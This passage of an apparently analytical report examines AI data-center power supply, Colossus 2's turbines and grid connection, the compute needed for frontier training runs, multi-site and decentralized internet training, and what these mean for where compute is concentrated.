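SpaceXAI could install turbines this quickly because Mississippi doesn't require an air permit for trailer-mounted turbines in their first year. The Southern Environmental Law Center argues that federal law does require a permit, because the turbines can't move by themselves and so count as stationary. In April 2026, the NAACP sued the company over the turbines. The groups behind the suit believed there were 33 turbines, but the state later confirmed 46.

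When the NAACP asked for an emergency order to shut down the Southaven turbines, the company replied that its data centers "cannot currently function" without them. The US Department of Justice asked the court to dismiss the case, partly on national security grounds. The court let the case go ahead, according to Ireland (2026), in *Mississippi Court Rejects SpaceX’s Bid to Toss Out Southaven Turbines Lawsuit*.

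By then, SpaceXAI had agreed with the state to remove all 69 temporary turbines (Nguyen, 2026, *SpaceXAI to remove 69 temporary turbines at Southaven facility by 2027*). The company expects the removal to take a year (Campbell, 2026, *SpaceXAI says it will take a year to fully remove unpermitted gas*).

A separate permit lets the company install 41 permanent turbines. Environmental lawyers appealed, but the state's permit board upheld the permit after a hearing on November 9 and 10 (Ireland 2026, *Mississippi Permit Board Affirms Past Ruling Allowing SpaceX's Turbines in Southaven*). The company has since begun installing permanent equipment. Tom's Hardware's *Elon Musk's xAI installs eight converted jet engines* describes what are probably the permit's eight largest units, at 50 MW each.

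The temporary turbines that the company has to remove had over 500 MW more capacity in July than the permanent turbines, which total about 1,240 MW. At the usual ratios, the 1,246 MW of IT power at Colossus 2 requires 1,500 to 1,740 MW of facility power. Without the temporary turbines, the plant won't be able to run today's campus at full load, let alone the 1,531 MW of IT power that Epoch AI projects for February 2027. SpaceX has ordered five much larger turbines with a total capacity of 1,900 MW, but the Southaven permit doesn't cover them.

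The new connection to TVA's grid could fill the gap. If it supplies almost a gigawatt, as Musk says, the campus will have about 2.2 GW, just enough for Epoch AI's projection. Focal News' *Musk's Colossus 2 AI Data Center Now Drawing Power From TVA Grid* (2026) reported on December 1 that the campus had connected. How much power it will get is less certain, because the only approval on record, from August, is for "more than" 100 MW.

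If the full gigawatt is available, SpaceXAI got it much faster than the usual 55 months. The Memphis utility was studying connections of 260 MW to 1.1 GW for the campus in May 2025, about 18 months before the announcement. SpaceXAI agreed to build the lines and transformers itself, and the old power plant site already had high-voltage lines. Few other places have those advantages, so 18 months is probably close to the fastest a company can expect.

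### Who bears the risk

Utilities worry that they will build power lines and plants for a customer that then leaves. A gas plant takes decades to pay off, while either side can end Anthropic's contract for the Memphis chips with 90 days' notice. Several medium-sized customers in different areas are safer for utilities than a single enormous one, because if one leaves, the utility can more easily find someone else to use the power.

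In October 2026, the utility Entergy acknowledged that its other customers might have to pay part of the roughly $20 billion power bill for Meta's Hyperion campus, according to Harress. That could happen even if Meta stays for the full 20 years of its agreement, because some of the power plants won't be paid off by then. Entergy still expects the project to save its other customers $4 billion over two decades but concedes that the savings aren't guaranteed.

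TVA shifted more of the risk to the customer. SpaceXAI pays for the equipment that connects it, and in August TVA's board raised rates by 10% for data centers above 5 MW. Terms like these make a utility more willing to accept a gigawatt customer. They also favor rich companies, since a smaller developer might not be able to pay for its own transmission lines.

Campuses also create problems for people who live nearby. In Southaven, a $7 million sound wall does little to muffle the turbines, and Gaffney compares their drone to a plane that takes off but never leaves. Harress reports that on November 3, 2026, voters across the US rejected data center projects and related measures.

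So far, local opposition has done more to change how Colossus 2 gets its power than to limit its size. The campus grew from 239 MW to 1,246 MW of IT power during the dispute. Opposition probably matters more for projects that haven't started, because voters can stop them before a company has spent billions of dollars.

### Which limits spread compute out

A limit encourages companies to spread compute across smaller sites if splitting a planned 2 GW campus into four 500 MW sites, each on a different grid, would get the chips running sooner. If splitting the campus would make no difference, the limit slows all building equally and doesn't affect any site's share of the world's compute.

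Splitting a campus across several sites would ease most of the limits on power. Several existing plants have 500 MW or more to spare, but Epoch AI found none with 2 GW. Each request to the grid would be smaller, no utility would depend so heavily on one customer, and no neighborhood would get all the turbines. The limits also vary by place. Asianet Newsable reported in November 2026 that, according to the IEA's World Energy Outlook, planned projects in Texas, Northern Virginia, Denmark and Finland far exceed what local grids can now support. A company can avoid those limits by building elsewhere.

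Splitting a campus into smaller sites wouldn't ease equipment shortages. Four small sites need as many chips as one large site, and about as many transformers and turbines if they make their own power. IEA's *Data centre electricity use surged in 2025* finds that supplies of turbines, transformers and advanced chips tightened over the previous year, and IEA's *Key questions on energy and AI* (2026) adds memory and chip packaging. These shortages are one reason the agency's forecast for data center electricity use in 2030 has barely changed since 2025, despite rapid growth in spending on AI.

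Money also mostly limits how much companies can build in total. *Trends in AI Supercomputers* projects that, if past trends continue, the leading AI supercomputer in 2030 would need $200 billion of hardware and 9 GW of power. The same hardware would cost about as much at ten sites as at one. Epoch AI found that investment in computing infrastructure had reached 1.4% of US GDP in early 2026, twice its earlier share. IEA's *The AI and energy nexus continues to evolve rapidly* points out that companies can no longer pay for all of this themselves, so construction depends on how much investors are willing to lend. If investors become less willing, companies will build less at both large and small sites.

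Gas turbines let a campus grow beyond what its grid can supply, which concentrates compute. But a turbine sent to Southaven can't go to another site, so only a few campuses can grow this way at the same time.

Power becomes harder to secure as a site grows. Many places can supply 500 MW, but 1 to 2 GW takes a new power plant or an unusually good grid connection, and more than about 6 GW would exceed what one of the best US transmission corridors can carry. Epoch AI expects companies to keep choosing the largest single sites they can get power for. Beyond about 10 GW, it expects them to link several sites, each with a few hundred megawatts to a few gigawatts.

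## Does training a frontier model need a gigawatt campus?

Training a frontier model in 2026 doesn't take a gigawatt campus. A run of 10^26 operations, more than Anthropic needed for most of the models it released that year, would use about 1.5% of Colossus 2 for three months. Developers want far more compute than that, mostly for experiments, but those don't all have to run in one place. Only the largest training runs might need more than one campus, and a company can spread those over distant sites if it lays enough fiber between them.

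### The smallest site that would do

The size of site a run needs depends on the number of operations, how long the developer will wait, and how much of the chips' peak speed the run achieves. An H100's peak is 1,979 trillion 8-bit operations per second. Chips spend much of a run waiting for data, so 30% of peak is a realistic average. Over 90 days, or 7.8 million seconds:

Operations per H100e = 1,979 trillion × 0.3 × 7.8 million = 4.6 × 10^21

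H100e needed = 10^26 ÷ (4.6 × 10^21) = about 22,000

The training run would need about 22,000 H100e, or 1.5% of the 1,475,000 at Colossus 2, and would draw about 18 MW of IT power at that site's efficiency. Microsoft's two buildings in San Antonio, with 45,000 H100e, could do two such runs at the same time. Huawei's Horinger campus, with 81,000 H100e, could in principle finish one in 24 days.

Less favorable assumptions raise the minimum, but not enough to require a huge site. Training runs in Epoch AI's database achieved between 17% and 55% of peak speed, which would put the minimum between 38,000 and 12,000 H100e. Some developers train in 16-bit arithmetic, which is more precise but runs at half the speed. At 17% of peak speed in 16-bit arithmetic, the run would need 76,000 H100e, only 5% of Colossus 2. Under the original assumptions, a developer willing to train for nine months would need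 about 7,200.

### How large recent runs were

Companies usually keep the size of their training runs secret. On December 4, 2026, Anthropic's chief science officer, Jared Kaplan, disclosed that most Claude models released that year, including some that set new performance records, took fewer than 10^26 operations to train, according to Radar Digital's *Anthropic compares Claude training with OpenAI's*. The disclosure appeared in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* (2026), an article about how developers could agree on limits to AI progress. The totals include the later stages of training as well as the first, as *backslashN's Shortform* (backslashN, 2026) points out.

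Other developers may need more compute. Anthropic cofounder Sam McCandlish thinks the company trains more efficiently than its rivals, though it can't see their data, according to IT之家's *Anthropic称今年多数Claude模型训练算力低于10²⁶FLOPs* (2026). Anthropic's statement also covers only "most" of its models, so some of its own runs may be larger. In a reply to backslashN, the commenter Vladimir Nesov supposes that Claude Fable 5, from Anthropic's most capable released series, took 3 × 10^26 operations to train. Nesov expects about five times that for the next large run, which Anthropic has delayed by at least six weeks. These are an outsider's guesses, but they help show how quickly the minimum site size grows.

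| Run | Operations | Arithmetic | H100e for 90 days | Compared with Colossus 2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Upper limit for most 2026 Claude models | 10^26 | 8-bit | 22,000 | 1.5% |
| Grok 4, the largest run Epoch AI knew of in 2025 | 5 × 10^26 | 8-bit | 108,000 | 7% |
| Claude Fable 5, as Nesov supposes | 3 × 10^26 | 16-bit | 130,000 | 9% |
| Anthropic's next large run, as Nesov guesses | 1.5 × 10^27 | 16-bit | 650,000 | 44% |

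All the rows assume 30% utilization, and the 8-bit arithmetic in the first two is an assumption too.

The number of sites that could train a frontier model depends heavily on which row counts as the frontier. The 99 sites in Epoch AI's database average about 167,000 H100e each, nearly eight times what a 10^26 run needs, and many sites outside the database must also be large enough. But only the five largest sites in the world have 650,000 H100e. The exact count matters little, because the next largest, Google's in Pryor, would finish the same run in 92 days instead of 90. Still, if Nesov's guess is about right, the number of sites falls from probably hundreds to a handful.

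Small runs also make it harder to regulate AI development by counting operations. California's SB 53 and New York's RAISE Act set the threshold for a frontier model at 10^26 operations, according to 机器之心's *Anthropic罕见公开损失曲线，曝光3代超强内部模型* (2026). Since June 2026, Anthropic has recommended a threshold of 10^25. A run of 10^25 operations would need only about 2,200 H100e, or a dozen of NVIDIA's 72-GPU racks.

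backslashN considers the disclosure bad news for proposed international agreements that would monitor large clusters, because smaller, unmonitored ones may soon be enough to train dangerous models. Nesov replies that this depends on how much compute the more dangerous capabilities take. By Nesov's reckoning, matching Fable 5 would still take about 10^26 operations even with the training improvements of 2026.

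### Why developers want far more

*Final training runs account for a minority of R&D compute spending* (Denain and Wu, 2026) estimates that final training runs took 9.6% of OpenAI's research spending on compute in 2024. For two smaller Chinese developers, Z.ai and MiniMax, it estimates 12.3% and 22.6% over roughly the following year. The rest paid for experiments, generating training data, and models that the companies never released.

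OpenAI is the only one of the three at the frontier, and its figure is two years old. The percentages also measure spending, not computation. Experiments leave chips idle more often than final runs do, so final runs probably account for a somewhat larger share of computation than of spending.

Anthropic's spending suggests that the gap is still wide. Denain and Wu assume that renting a chip similar to the H100 costs $1.50 to $3.00 an hour. At those prices, renting 22,000 H100s for 90 days would cost $70 million to $140 million. Anthropic spent almost $10 billion on compute and infrastructure in the third quarter of 2026 alone (Josh You 2026, *Anthropic’s compute spending is increasing by 4x per year*), enough for roughly 70 to 140 such runs. Research took the larger part of its compute bill in the first half of the year (Downing 2026, *Anthropic’s IPO filing shows most of its compute goes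 to R&D*), so serving customers doesn't explain most of the difference.

Developers spend this much because they have to test research ideas to find out which ones work. In *R&D compute explains much of Anthropic's acceleration*, Tadepalli (2026) uses a formula in which progress is proportional to research labor to the power of 0.55 times research compute to the power of 0.45, so doubling compute with the same staff speeds up progress by 37%. The exponents are assumptions, but the formula illustrates why a company might keep adding chips even if its final runs stayed the same size. According to 机器之心, Kaplan thinks a developer could stay at the frontier without any single run above 10^26 operations, though it would still need a great deal of compute for everything else.

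Some of that compute goes to reinforcement learning, a later stage of training in which the model attempts tasks and the training process rewards good results. It can improve a model without a larger pretraining run, the first stage of training. For example, Claude 3.5, 3.6 and 3.7 Sonnet were almost equally good at predicting text after pretraining, but Radar Digital reports that they scored 130, 133 and 140 on Anthropic's index of capabilities.

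Little of this work has to happen in one place. A company can run separate experiments at separate sites. In reinforcement learning, many machines can generate attempts independently, and Epoch AI considers that work easier to divide than pretraining. Demand for research compute therefore better explains why Anthropic rents chips at so many sites than why anyone builds a gigawatt campus. The technical reasons for building one are very large pretraining runs and experiments big enough to show whether an idea still works at that scale.

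Those runs may soon need more chips at once. Epoch AI found that training time for frontier language models has grown about 1.4-fold a year since 2020, and that longer training accounts for about a third of the growth in the size of runs since 2018. It argues that, for economic reasons, runs longer than about nine months aren't worthwhile. On the current trend, frontier runs will reach that limit around 2027. After that, developers will need more or faster chips to make runs larger.

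### How several sites train one model

A language model contains billions or trillions of numbers called parameters, which training adjusts in small steps. At each step, the chips process a batch of text and calculate a gradient, which gives the direction and relative size of the parameter changes that would improve the model's predictions.

The simplest way to divide this work between sites is data parallelism. Each site keeps a full copy of the model and processes a share of each batch proportional to its compute. The sites then exchange and combine their gradients, and apply the same update to every copy. Without this exchange, each site would train a different model on less data.

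An exchange takes time for two reasons. The signal has to travel the length of the fiber, and the link can carry only so much data per second. A gradient typically takes 16 bits for each parameter, so:

Exchange time = distance × 5 microseconds per km + parameters × 16 bits ÷ bandwidth

For a model with 2 trillion parameters, the size of Meta's Llama 4 Behemoth, the gradient is 32 terabits. MAREA, a cable under the Atlantic, can carry 200 terabits per second. A link with that capacity between two sites 1,000 km apart would take 160 milliseconds to send the gradient, plus 5 milliseconds for the signal to travel the distance. If each batch took five seconds to process, the exchange would add about 3% to the training time.

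Larger batches would mean fewer exchanges, but only up to a point. A larger batch gives a more accurate gradient, but beyond the critical batch size, more text barely improves it and most of the extra computation is wasted. Methods such as DiLoCo instead let each site take many steps between exchanges, which matters most when connections are slow.

### A 10 GW run across 23 sites

Epoch AI worked out what it would take to train one model across data centers beside the 23 gas plants it had found with spare power. A 4,800 km ring of fiber would connect the sites, which would have 10 GW of facility power in total. The model would have 72 trillion parameters and use 4 trillion of them for each token (a word or part of a word).

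| Quantity | Calculation | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Hardware | 10 GW ÷ 196 kW per rack, including cooling | 51,000 racks with 3.7 million GPUs |
| Operations in 100 days | 51,000 racks × 3.6 × 10^17 per second × 30% × 8.64 million seconds | About 5 × 10^28 |
| Training steps | 2,000 trillion tokens ÷ 1.1 billion per batch | 1.8 million |
| Time to process a batch | 100 days ÷ 1.8 million steps | About 4.8 seconds |
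| Signal delay | 4,800 km × 5 microseconds | 24 milliseconds |
| Time to send the gradient | 72 trillion × 16 bits ÷ 6 petabits per second | About 190 milliseconds |
| Whole exchange | 24 + 190 milliseconds | About 220 milliseconds |

A petabit is a thousand terabits, so each link in the ring would have 30 times the capacity of MAREA. It would need about 120 pairs of fibers, each carrying 64 channels of 800 gigabits per second.

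Each site would pass partial sums of the gradients to its neighbors, in both directions around the ring, until every site had the total. Each link would carry about one gradient's worth of data, however many sites there were. Switching equipment adds 28 microseconds of delay per site, which is negligible for 23 sites but wouldn't be for thousands.

If the chips did nothing during each exchange, a 100-day run would take just under five days longer. In practice the delay would be shorter, because the sites could start sending gradients for some parts of the model while still calculating the rest.

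The distance between sites matters little compared with bandwidth. Doubling the length of the ring would add 24 milliseconds to each exchange, while halving the bandwidth would add about 190. A company that can afford enough fiber can therefore put its sites almost anywhere on a continent.

The network connecting the sites would cost $410 million, less than half a percent of the $90 billion that Epoch AI estimates for constructing the data centers. The racks would cost another $150 billion. Burying the fiber would cost about $53,000 per kilometer, and the fiber itself another $6,700, for a total of about $290 million. Each site would also need about 240 network switches at roughly $20,000 each, which adds $120 million.

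That price is probably too low. The listed costs don't appear to include the devices that turn electrical signals into light and back for each channel. With 23 links, 7,500 channels per link and a device at each end of every channel, the ring would need 345,000 of them. At an assumed $10,000 each, they would cost about $3.5 billion and raise the network's share of construction costs to more than 4%, which would still be a small price for access to 10 GW of power.

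The batch size is a more serious uncertainty. No one has trained a model on 2,000 trillion tokens, so Epoch AI extrapolated from research that found the critical batch size growing with roughly the square root of the amount of training data. The result, 1.1 billion tokens, is about 17 times the largest batch that the Chinese developer DeepSeek used for its V3 model. If the true limit were half of 1.1 billion, the sites would have to exchange gradients twice as often, and the exchanges would lengthen training by up to 9%. At DeepSeek's batch size, they would lengthen it by up to 80%. More bandwidth could shorten each exchange, but not below the 24 milliseconds the signal takes to travel.

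In other respects the design is deliberately demanding. It assumes all the compute goes to pretraining, but a real developer would use much of it for generating data and reinforcement learning, which need less communication.

### What companies have done so far

Google trained Gemini 2.5 across several buildings with data parallelism, according to Epoch AI. Epoch estimates that the run used two to four buildings and between 20 and 200 MW, and suspects that the buildings were close together, perhaps all on the New Albany campus. If so, they would count as one site, and the run would be evidence that the method works, but not that it works over long distances. The power estimate is further evidence that a leading model of 2025 didn't need a gigawatt.

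When OpenAI released GPT-4.5 in February 2025, it said it had trained the model across multiple data centers. That isn't much evidence that the data centers were far apart, since neighboring buildings can count as separate ones.

A test by NVIDIA in May 2025 is better evidence on distance. The company trained a model with 340 billion parameters across two data centers 1,000 km apart and reported about 96% of single-site speed. At 16 bits per parameter, the model's gradient would be about 5.4 terabits, roughly 1/200 the size of the gradient in the 10 GW design. The test supports Epoch AI's claim that distance is manageable, but it doesn't show whether a network can handle a model 200 times larger.

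Microsoft has built the largest known link of this kind, between its Fairwater campuses in Wisconsin and Atlanta. The campuses are roughly 700 miles (1,100 km) apart, GeekWire reports. A signal takes about 6 milliseconds to travel that distance one way. The link is a dedicated optical network that also connects some of Microsoft's older AI supercomputers, according to Data Center Frontier's *Microsoft’s Fairwater Atlanta and the Rise of the Distributed AI Supercomputer*.

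The two campuses together have about 1,005 MW of IT power, with 636 MW in Atlanta and 369 MW in Wisconsin. If the chips are similar, Atlanta would process about 63% of each batch, and the two campuses would have around 1.2 million H100e. That is more than any single campus except Colossus 2, so the link may already give Microsoft the equivalent of a gigawatt campus.

It is unclear whether Microsoft or OpenAI has used the pair this way. In Microsoft's *From Wisconsin to Atlanta*, general manager Alistair Speirs describes "a network of sites supporting that one job". This explains why the company built the network, but doesn't prove that a particular frontier model was trained at both campuses. The same fiber would be useful for moving data or dividing up reinforcement learning.

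### Do companies fill one campus first?

Many 2026 building plans fit Epoch AI's 2025 forecast that companies would link distant sites only when no single site could get enough power. Microsoft is expanding Fairwater Wisconsin toward 2.3 GW of IT power, Meta has announced 5 GW for Hyperion, and SpaceX wants a 6 GW site in Arizona. Crusoe's earlier plan for a 1.8 GW campus in Wyoming left room to grow to 10 GW.

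Microsoft linked its campuses before it ran out of room. It announced the connection when neither campus had reached a gigawatt and Wisconsin still had years of construction ahead. OpenAI's decision to build elsewhere instead of expanding at Abilene may be another example, though its reasons may have had nothing to do with training. The two cases suggest that companies will spread out across sites earlier than Epoch AI expected, while still building very large campuses.

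Better chips could also postpone the need for links. Epoch AI's 10 GW design uses GB200 processors. Epoch expects newer processors at Stargate Shackelford and projects that the campus will have 3.6 million H100e from 1,400 MW of IT power by November 2028, about twice as much compute per megawatt. At 30% utilization, that campus alone could do the design's 5 × 10^28 operations in about nine months, roughly the longest a run is worth continuing. Today's largest campus, Colossus 2, could already do much more computation than known training runs have used. In 90 days, it could do almost 7 × 10^27 operations, about 14 times what Grok 4 took.

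A company with a campus like that has little reason to train one model across several sites. Linking sites is more useful to a company that has plenty of compute but no single site large enough. For example, Nesov expects a training run from Anthropic that none of Google's three tracked sites in central Ohio could finish alone in 90 days, but their combined 786,000 H100e would be enough.

### More places, the same owner

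Linking sites spreads compute over more places without giving anyone else control of it. If a company built the 10 GW design as 23 equal sites instead of one campus, its contribution to the Herfindahl-Hirschman index for sites would fall by a factor of 23, but its contribution to the index for owners would not change.

The technique also does little to help small developers, who would still have to own or rent millions of chips and pay for dedicated fiber between them. Over a typical business connection of 10 gigabits per second, sending the design's gradient once would take 32 hours.

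Inspectors would have to travel more to cover 23 sites, but the sites would probably not be much harder to find, because even the smallest would have 300 MW of capacity and stand beside a gas plant. Epoch AI also considered dividing a training run among more than a thousand sites, but concluded that very small data centers would offer little advantage except perhaps concealment.

Spreading a training run across sites only partly protects it from local failures. If one of the 23 sites lost power, the other 22 would still have it, but they couldn't complete the next exchange as planned. The company would have to divide the missing site's share of each batch among the others before training could continue.

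## Can small, scattered machines train a frontier model over the internet?

Nobody is known to have trained a frontier model over ordinary internet connections. Covenant-72B, the largest training run over such connections with published details, took about 4.8 × 10^23 operations, which Colossus 2 could do in about nine minutes. Slow connections used to be the main obstacle, but researchers have found ways around much of that problem. Getting people to contribute enough chips is harder.

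### Why an ordinary connection is too slow

A company that trains one model at several distant sites can lay its own fiber between them. A typical home connection uploads only about 60 megabits per second. Epoch AI's *How far can decentralized training over the internet scale?* (2025) works out how long machines with such connections would take to train a model the size of DeepSeek-V3 by plain data parallelism, exchanging full gradients after every batch. V3 has 671 billion parameters, and its training took about 235,000 batches. Each machine has to send and receive about one gradient per batch, at 32 bits per parameter:

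Time per exchange = 2 × 671 billion × 32 bits ÷ 60 megabits per second = about 8 days

Total = 235,000 × 8 days = about 5,000 years

### Sending less

One remedy is to exchange results less often. In DiLoCo, a method from 2023, each machine or group of machines starts with the same copy of the model and takes many "inner steps" on its own data. It then sends the others the change in its parameters. Averaging these changes and applying the result to the shared model is an "outer step". The DiLoCo paper found that groups could take up to 500 inner steps between exchanges with only a small loss of quality, which would cut the 5,000 years to 10.

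Machines can also use fewer bits for each number. INTELLECT-1, a run organized by the company Prime Intellect, used 8 bits instead of 32. A later version of DiLoCo used 4, which would cut the 10 years to 15 months. That version also sends part of the model while the chips keep computing, so they spend less time waiting.

Another saving comes from sending only the largest changes. In Covenant-72B, as Lidin, Sarfi and colleagues (2026), in *Covenant-72B*, explain, each participant divided most of the model into blocks of 4,096 parameters and sent only the 64 largest changes in each block. Each change took 14 bits, 2 for its value and 12 for its position in the block:

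Reduction = (4,096 × 32 bits) ÷ (64 × 14 bits) = about 146-fold

Participants kept a running total of the changes they hadn't sent and added most of it to the next round, so they eventually sent small but persistent changes too.

In each round, Covenant's chips computed for 20 minutes and exchanged results for 70 seconds. INTELLECT-1's model was one seventh the size, but its chips computed for 38 minutes and exchanged results for about 8 minutes.

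Covenant's participants probably had much better connections than a household does. Lidin and colleagues give a download limit of 500 megabits per second. At that speed, downloading 19 compressed updates of about 16 gigabits each would take 10 minutes, rather than the reported 70 seconds. The shorter time would make sense if the limit applied separately to each of a participant's eight GPUs.

### Splitting the model between machines

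With these methods, every participant needs enough memory for the whole model. Covenant required at least eight NVIDIA B200s, which rent for about $50 an hour. Smaller machines can take part if each holds only a few of the model's layers and passes its intermediate results, called activations, to a machine that holds the next few.

This takes even more communication. Snewin, in *Pluralis' Multi-party Training Stack*, gives the example of a model with 7.5 billion parameters and 32 layers. The activations for one stretch of text take up 67 megabytes. At 100 megabits per second, sending them to the next layer takes 5 seconds, and one pass through all the layers takes almost 3 minutes. Pluralis, a company that builds such systems, designs its models so that 100 times fewer numbers can represent the activations, which cuts each transfer to 0.05 seconds.

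Slow connections matter less for larger models. Doubling the width of a model's layers doubles the activations that machines send each other but quadruples the computation, so the machines spend a smaller share of their time communicating.

The system also has to cope with machines that drop out. *Agora* (Avraham, Shevchenko and colleagues, 2026) reports 669 arrivals and 607 departures during Pluralis's 40-day run in 2026. Several machines held each part of the model, so the software could reroute work when one left. In smaller tests, training suffered only when fewer than about 85% of the machines took part in averaging their results. But the developers set a minimum connection speed of 200 megabits per second, which many homes don't have.

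### Reinforcement learning

Slow connections are less of a problem in reinforcement learning because the machines that generate attempts can use a copy of the model that is a few updates old instead of waiting for each new version. In INTELLECT-2, Prime Intellect used more than 800 machines to improve an existing model with 32 billion parameters. The machines that generated attempts had four times as much compute as those that updated the model.

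Even laptops can help. *RL Post-Training on Macs* (Miahi) describes an experiment in which 14 Macs in four countries generated attempts and a single B200 did the training. The model's success rate on questions about biomedical research rose from 29% to 63%. However, both projects started with models that others had pretrained. Prime Intellect also ran the larger successor to its project, INTELLECT-3, in a centralized setting.

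### The price in quality

Groups that train separately drift apart between exchanges, and averaging their results doesn't fully repair this. According to Epoch AI, going from one group to eight costs about as much quality as cutting training compute by a factor of 1.5. If every further eightfold increase costs the same again:

Compute penalty = 1.5^(log₈ of the number of groups)

The penalty would be 2.25 for 64 groups and about 6 for 10,000.

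For example, a run of 10^26 operations needs about 22,000 H100e for 90 days. A Covenant participant with eight B200s has about 20 H100e. At $50 an hour per participant, the run would take 1,100 participants and $120 million without the penalty, or about 6,000 participants and $650 million with it. Dividing the work among only 64 groups would cost about $270 million, but each group would need about 310 B200s, which is already a small data center.

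These figures extrapolate from a result for eight groups, far beyond what anyone has tested, and newer methods may do better. *SPICE* (November 2026) finds that sending fewer numbers to more partners limits the loss of quality as groups are added.

### The runs so far

This table estimates the operations in each pretraining run with the standard approximation of 6 × parameters × tokens.

| Run | Year | Parameters | Tokens | Operations |
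|---|---|---|---|---|
| INTELLECT-1 | 2024 | 10 billion | 1 trillion | 6 × 10^22 |
| Consilience | 2025 | 40 billion | 1.2 trillion | 2.9 × 10^23 |
| Node0-7.5B | 2025 | 7.5 billion | 37 billion | 1.6 × 10^21 |
| Covenant-72B | 2026 | 72 billion | 1.1 trillion | 4.8 × 10^23 |
| Pluralis-8B | 2026 | 8.6 billion | 532 billion | 2.7 × 10^22 |
| Orion-100B | 2026 | 100 billion | 1.1 billion | 6.6 × 10^20 |
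| Pluralis-13B | 2026 | 13 billion | 62 billion | 4.9 × 10^21 |

The early models were weak. On MMLU, a multiple-choice test where guessing scores 25%, INTELLECT-1 scored 33% and Consilience 24%. Nous Research's *The Next Phase of Psyche* presents Consilience as proof that the method worked and announces several new models aimed at quality.

Pluralis tested Protocol Models, its method for splitting models, on a model with 8 billion parameters before opening its runs to the public. Node0-7.5B had 303 participants and over 1,700 consumer GPUs. Pluralis-8B got 63% as much training per unit of computing power as a group of data-center H100s would, and its predictions were almost as good as those of a centrally trained model.

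Covenant-72B scored 67% on MMLU, slightly more than Meta's Llama 2 70B, a 2023 model trained on nearly twice as much text. According to *ImportAI 449* (2026), Covenant-72B would have pleased users in 2023 or 2024 but is a bit old-fashioned for 2026.

Anyone with the hardware could join Covenant. It ran on Bittensor, a blockchain network that pays participants in its own token, TAO. To keep out faulty or dishonest work, a program tested whether participants' updates improved the model's predictions. On average, 24 participants submitted updates in each round and the system used updates from 17 of them, with a maximum of 20. At one point so few participated that the developers had to lengthen the training schedule.

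### What happened after Covenant

The developer, Covenant AI, finished the model but left Bittensor on April 9, 2026. Its founder, Sam Dare, accused Bittensor's co-founder Jacob Steeves of controlling a network meant to have no single controller, according to The Block's *'It is decentralization theatre'* (2026). The Block's *Bittensor co-founder denies suspending subnet emissions after Covenant AI exit* (2026) reports that Steeves denied a central allegation, that he had suspended payments to Covenant's projects. Dare said the company would continue its work elsewhere.

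According to TAO Daily, Steeves replaced Covenant's project with a contest called Teutonic and promised a trillion-parameter model. The contest ended in August with a model of 8.6 billion parameters. Dendrite Holdings' *Teutonic-I 10B* reports that this model beat Covenant-72B on an average of 11 tests, but doesn't identify the training data or show that the test questions were excluded from it. Competitors trained separately, each starting from the best model so far, so the contest was closer to a relay than to a single run across many machines. They didn't have to report their hardware or training time, so there is no compute total to compare with Covenant's.

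Orion-100B had more parameters than Covenant but was trained with about 1/700 of the computation. Cruz reports in *Orion-100B* that the developers stopped after about two days because of the cost. They had split the model across 48 older A100 chips in five US data centers and trained about 65% as fast as the same chips would in one place. At its average speed, the system would have needed nearly four years to train on as much text as Covenant did. Another company, 0G, advertises a test with 107 billion parameters, but that figure also describes the model's size rather than the total amount of training.

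### Can these networks gather enough chips?

Epoch AI argued in December 2025 that network connections would probably not stop training over the internet from reaching the frontier. It estimated that better compression would let INTELLECT-1's network train a model eight times larger. A model that size should be trained on about eight times as much text, so the run would use about 64 times as much compute. Overlapping more of the communication with computation could multiply that by four, to about 1.5 × 10^25 operations. That is less than 10^26 but far more than any training run over the internet has used.

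At the time, the largest training runs over the internet were about 1,000 times smaller than frontier runs. They had grown about 20-fold a year since 2020, compared with 5-fold at the frontier. The gap was therefore shrinking fourfold a year, and at that rate it would close in about five and a half years. Epoch AI doubted that this would happen by 2030, because organizers would struggle to gather enough chips.

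So far, 2026 supports that doubt. Covenant-72B used only about 1.6 times as much compute as Consilience, and no later run with published details has used more than Covenant-72B. Another 20-fold increase would have required a run of about 6 × 10^24 operations. One year is weak evidence, since records come in jumps and Covenant was already training when Epoch AI made its forecast. Pluralis, however, increased its own compute 17-fold between its 2025 run and its largest run of 2026.

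The gap in computing speed may also have been larger than Epoch AI thought. It estimated that Covenant's network performed 9 × 10^17 operations per second, about 300 times fewer than a leading data center. But the batch sizes and round lengths that Lidin and colleagues report imply only about 7 × 10^16, over 4,000 times fewer than the data center.

However, the gap in compute may be smaller. Most of Anthropic's 2026 models took fewer than 10^26 operations, a threshold about 200 times Covenant's total rather than 1,000 times. A network that matched those runs in size would still lack the research that made them so efficient.

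Epoch AI looked at two older projects to see how large a network could become. Folding@home, in which volunteers lent their computers to simulate proteins, peaked at 2.4 × 10^18 operations per second, about 35 times Covenant's speed. At that rate, a 100-day training run would total 2 × 10^25 operations, similar to GPT-4 but only a fifth of 10^26.

Bitcoin mining suggests a much higher limit. Miners own about $30 billion of equipment, and Epoch AI estimates that the same amount spent on AI hardware could support a training run of 3 × 10^27 FLOP. Mining machines can't train language models, so the comparison indicates how much people might invest, not how many suitable chips are available. Miners invest because they expect to be paid. Covenant's participants were also paid, but in a token that fell 15% within two hours of the developer's exit.

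A May 2026 snapshot of Pluralis' *AGORA* dashboard shows the company itself providing 92% of the compute for the Pluralis-8B run. Volunteers provided the other 8%, equivalent to about two H100s, though their share may have been higher at other times.

A few donated racks can outdo all of these networks. The Huang Foundation, named for NVIDIA's chief executive and his wife, donated compute for Marin, an open model whose pretraining was due to finish on December 1, according to Open Athena's *Marin's 535 billion parameter model training run launched* (2026). Huxiu's *斯坦福大学启动Marin项目，训练5350亿参数大模型并全程公开训练过程* (2026) gives the plan as 2.7 × 10^24 operations, almost six times Covenant's computation, in about three months on 11 of NVIDIA's 72-GPU racks.

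### The builders' case

People who build these networks expect payment to attract enough computing power. Gensyn's *GPT@home* argues that paid networks can gather more compute than the largest planned cloud clusters, often by several orders of magnitude. Avraham and colleagues want contributors to own a share of the models they train. In their system no participant holds the whole model, so the network could charge for access to it and pay the people who supplied the chips.

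Cruz thinks Covenant's approach can't reach the frontier, because few people can supply eight B200s and adding more copies of a model brings diminishing returns. Splitting the model across machines lets someone join with one A100 for $1.25 an hour, but the computation costs more. The 16 A100s that hold one copy of Orion cost $20 an hour, 40% as much as eight B200s, and do only about a quarter as much arithmetic. Cruz hopes to close that gap with interruptible machines, which can cost up to 90% less.

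Large companies can use the same methods. In April, Google DeepMind (2026) described a version of DiLoCo that works at internet speeds and can combine different generations of Google's chips in one run. Google can use it to train on its own idle chips without recruiting anyone.

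## How much inference runs outside the large sites, including on personal devices?

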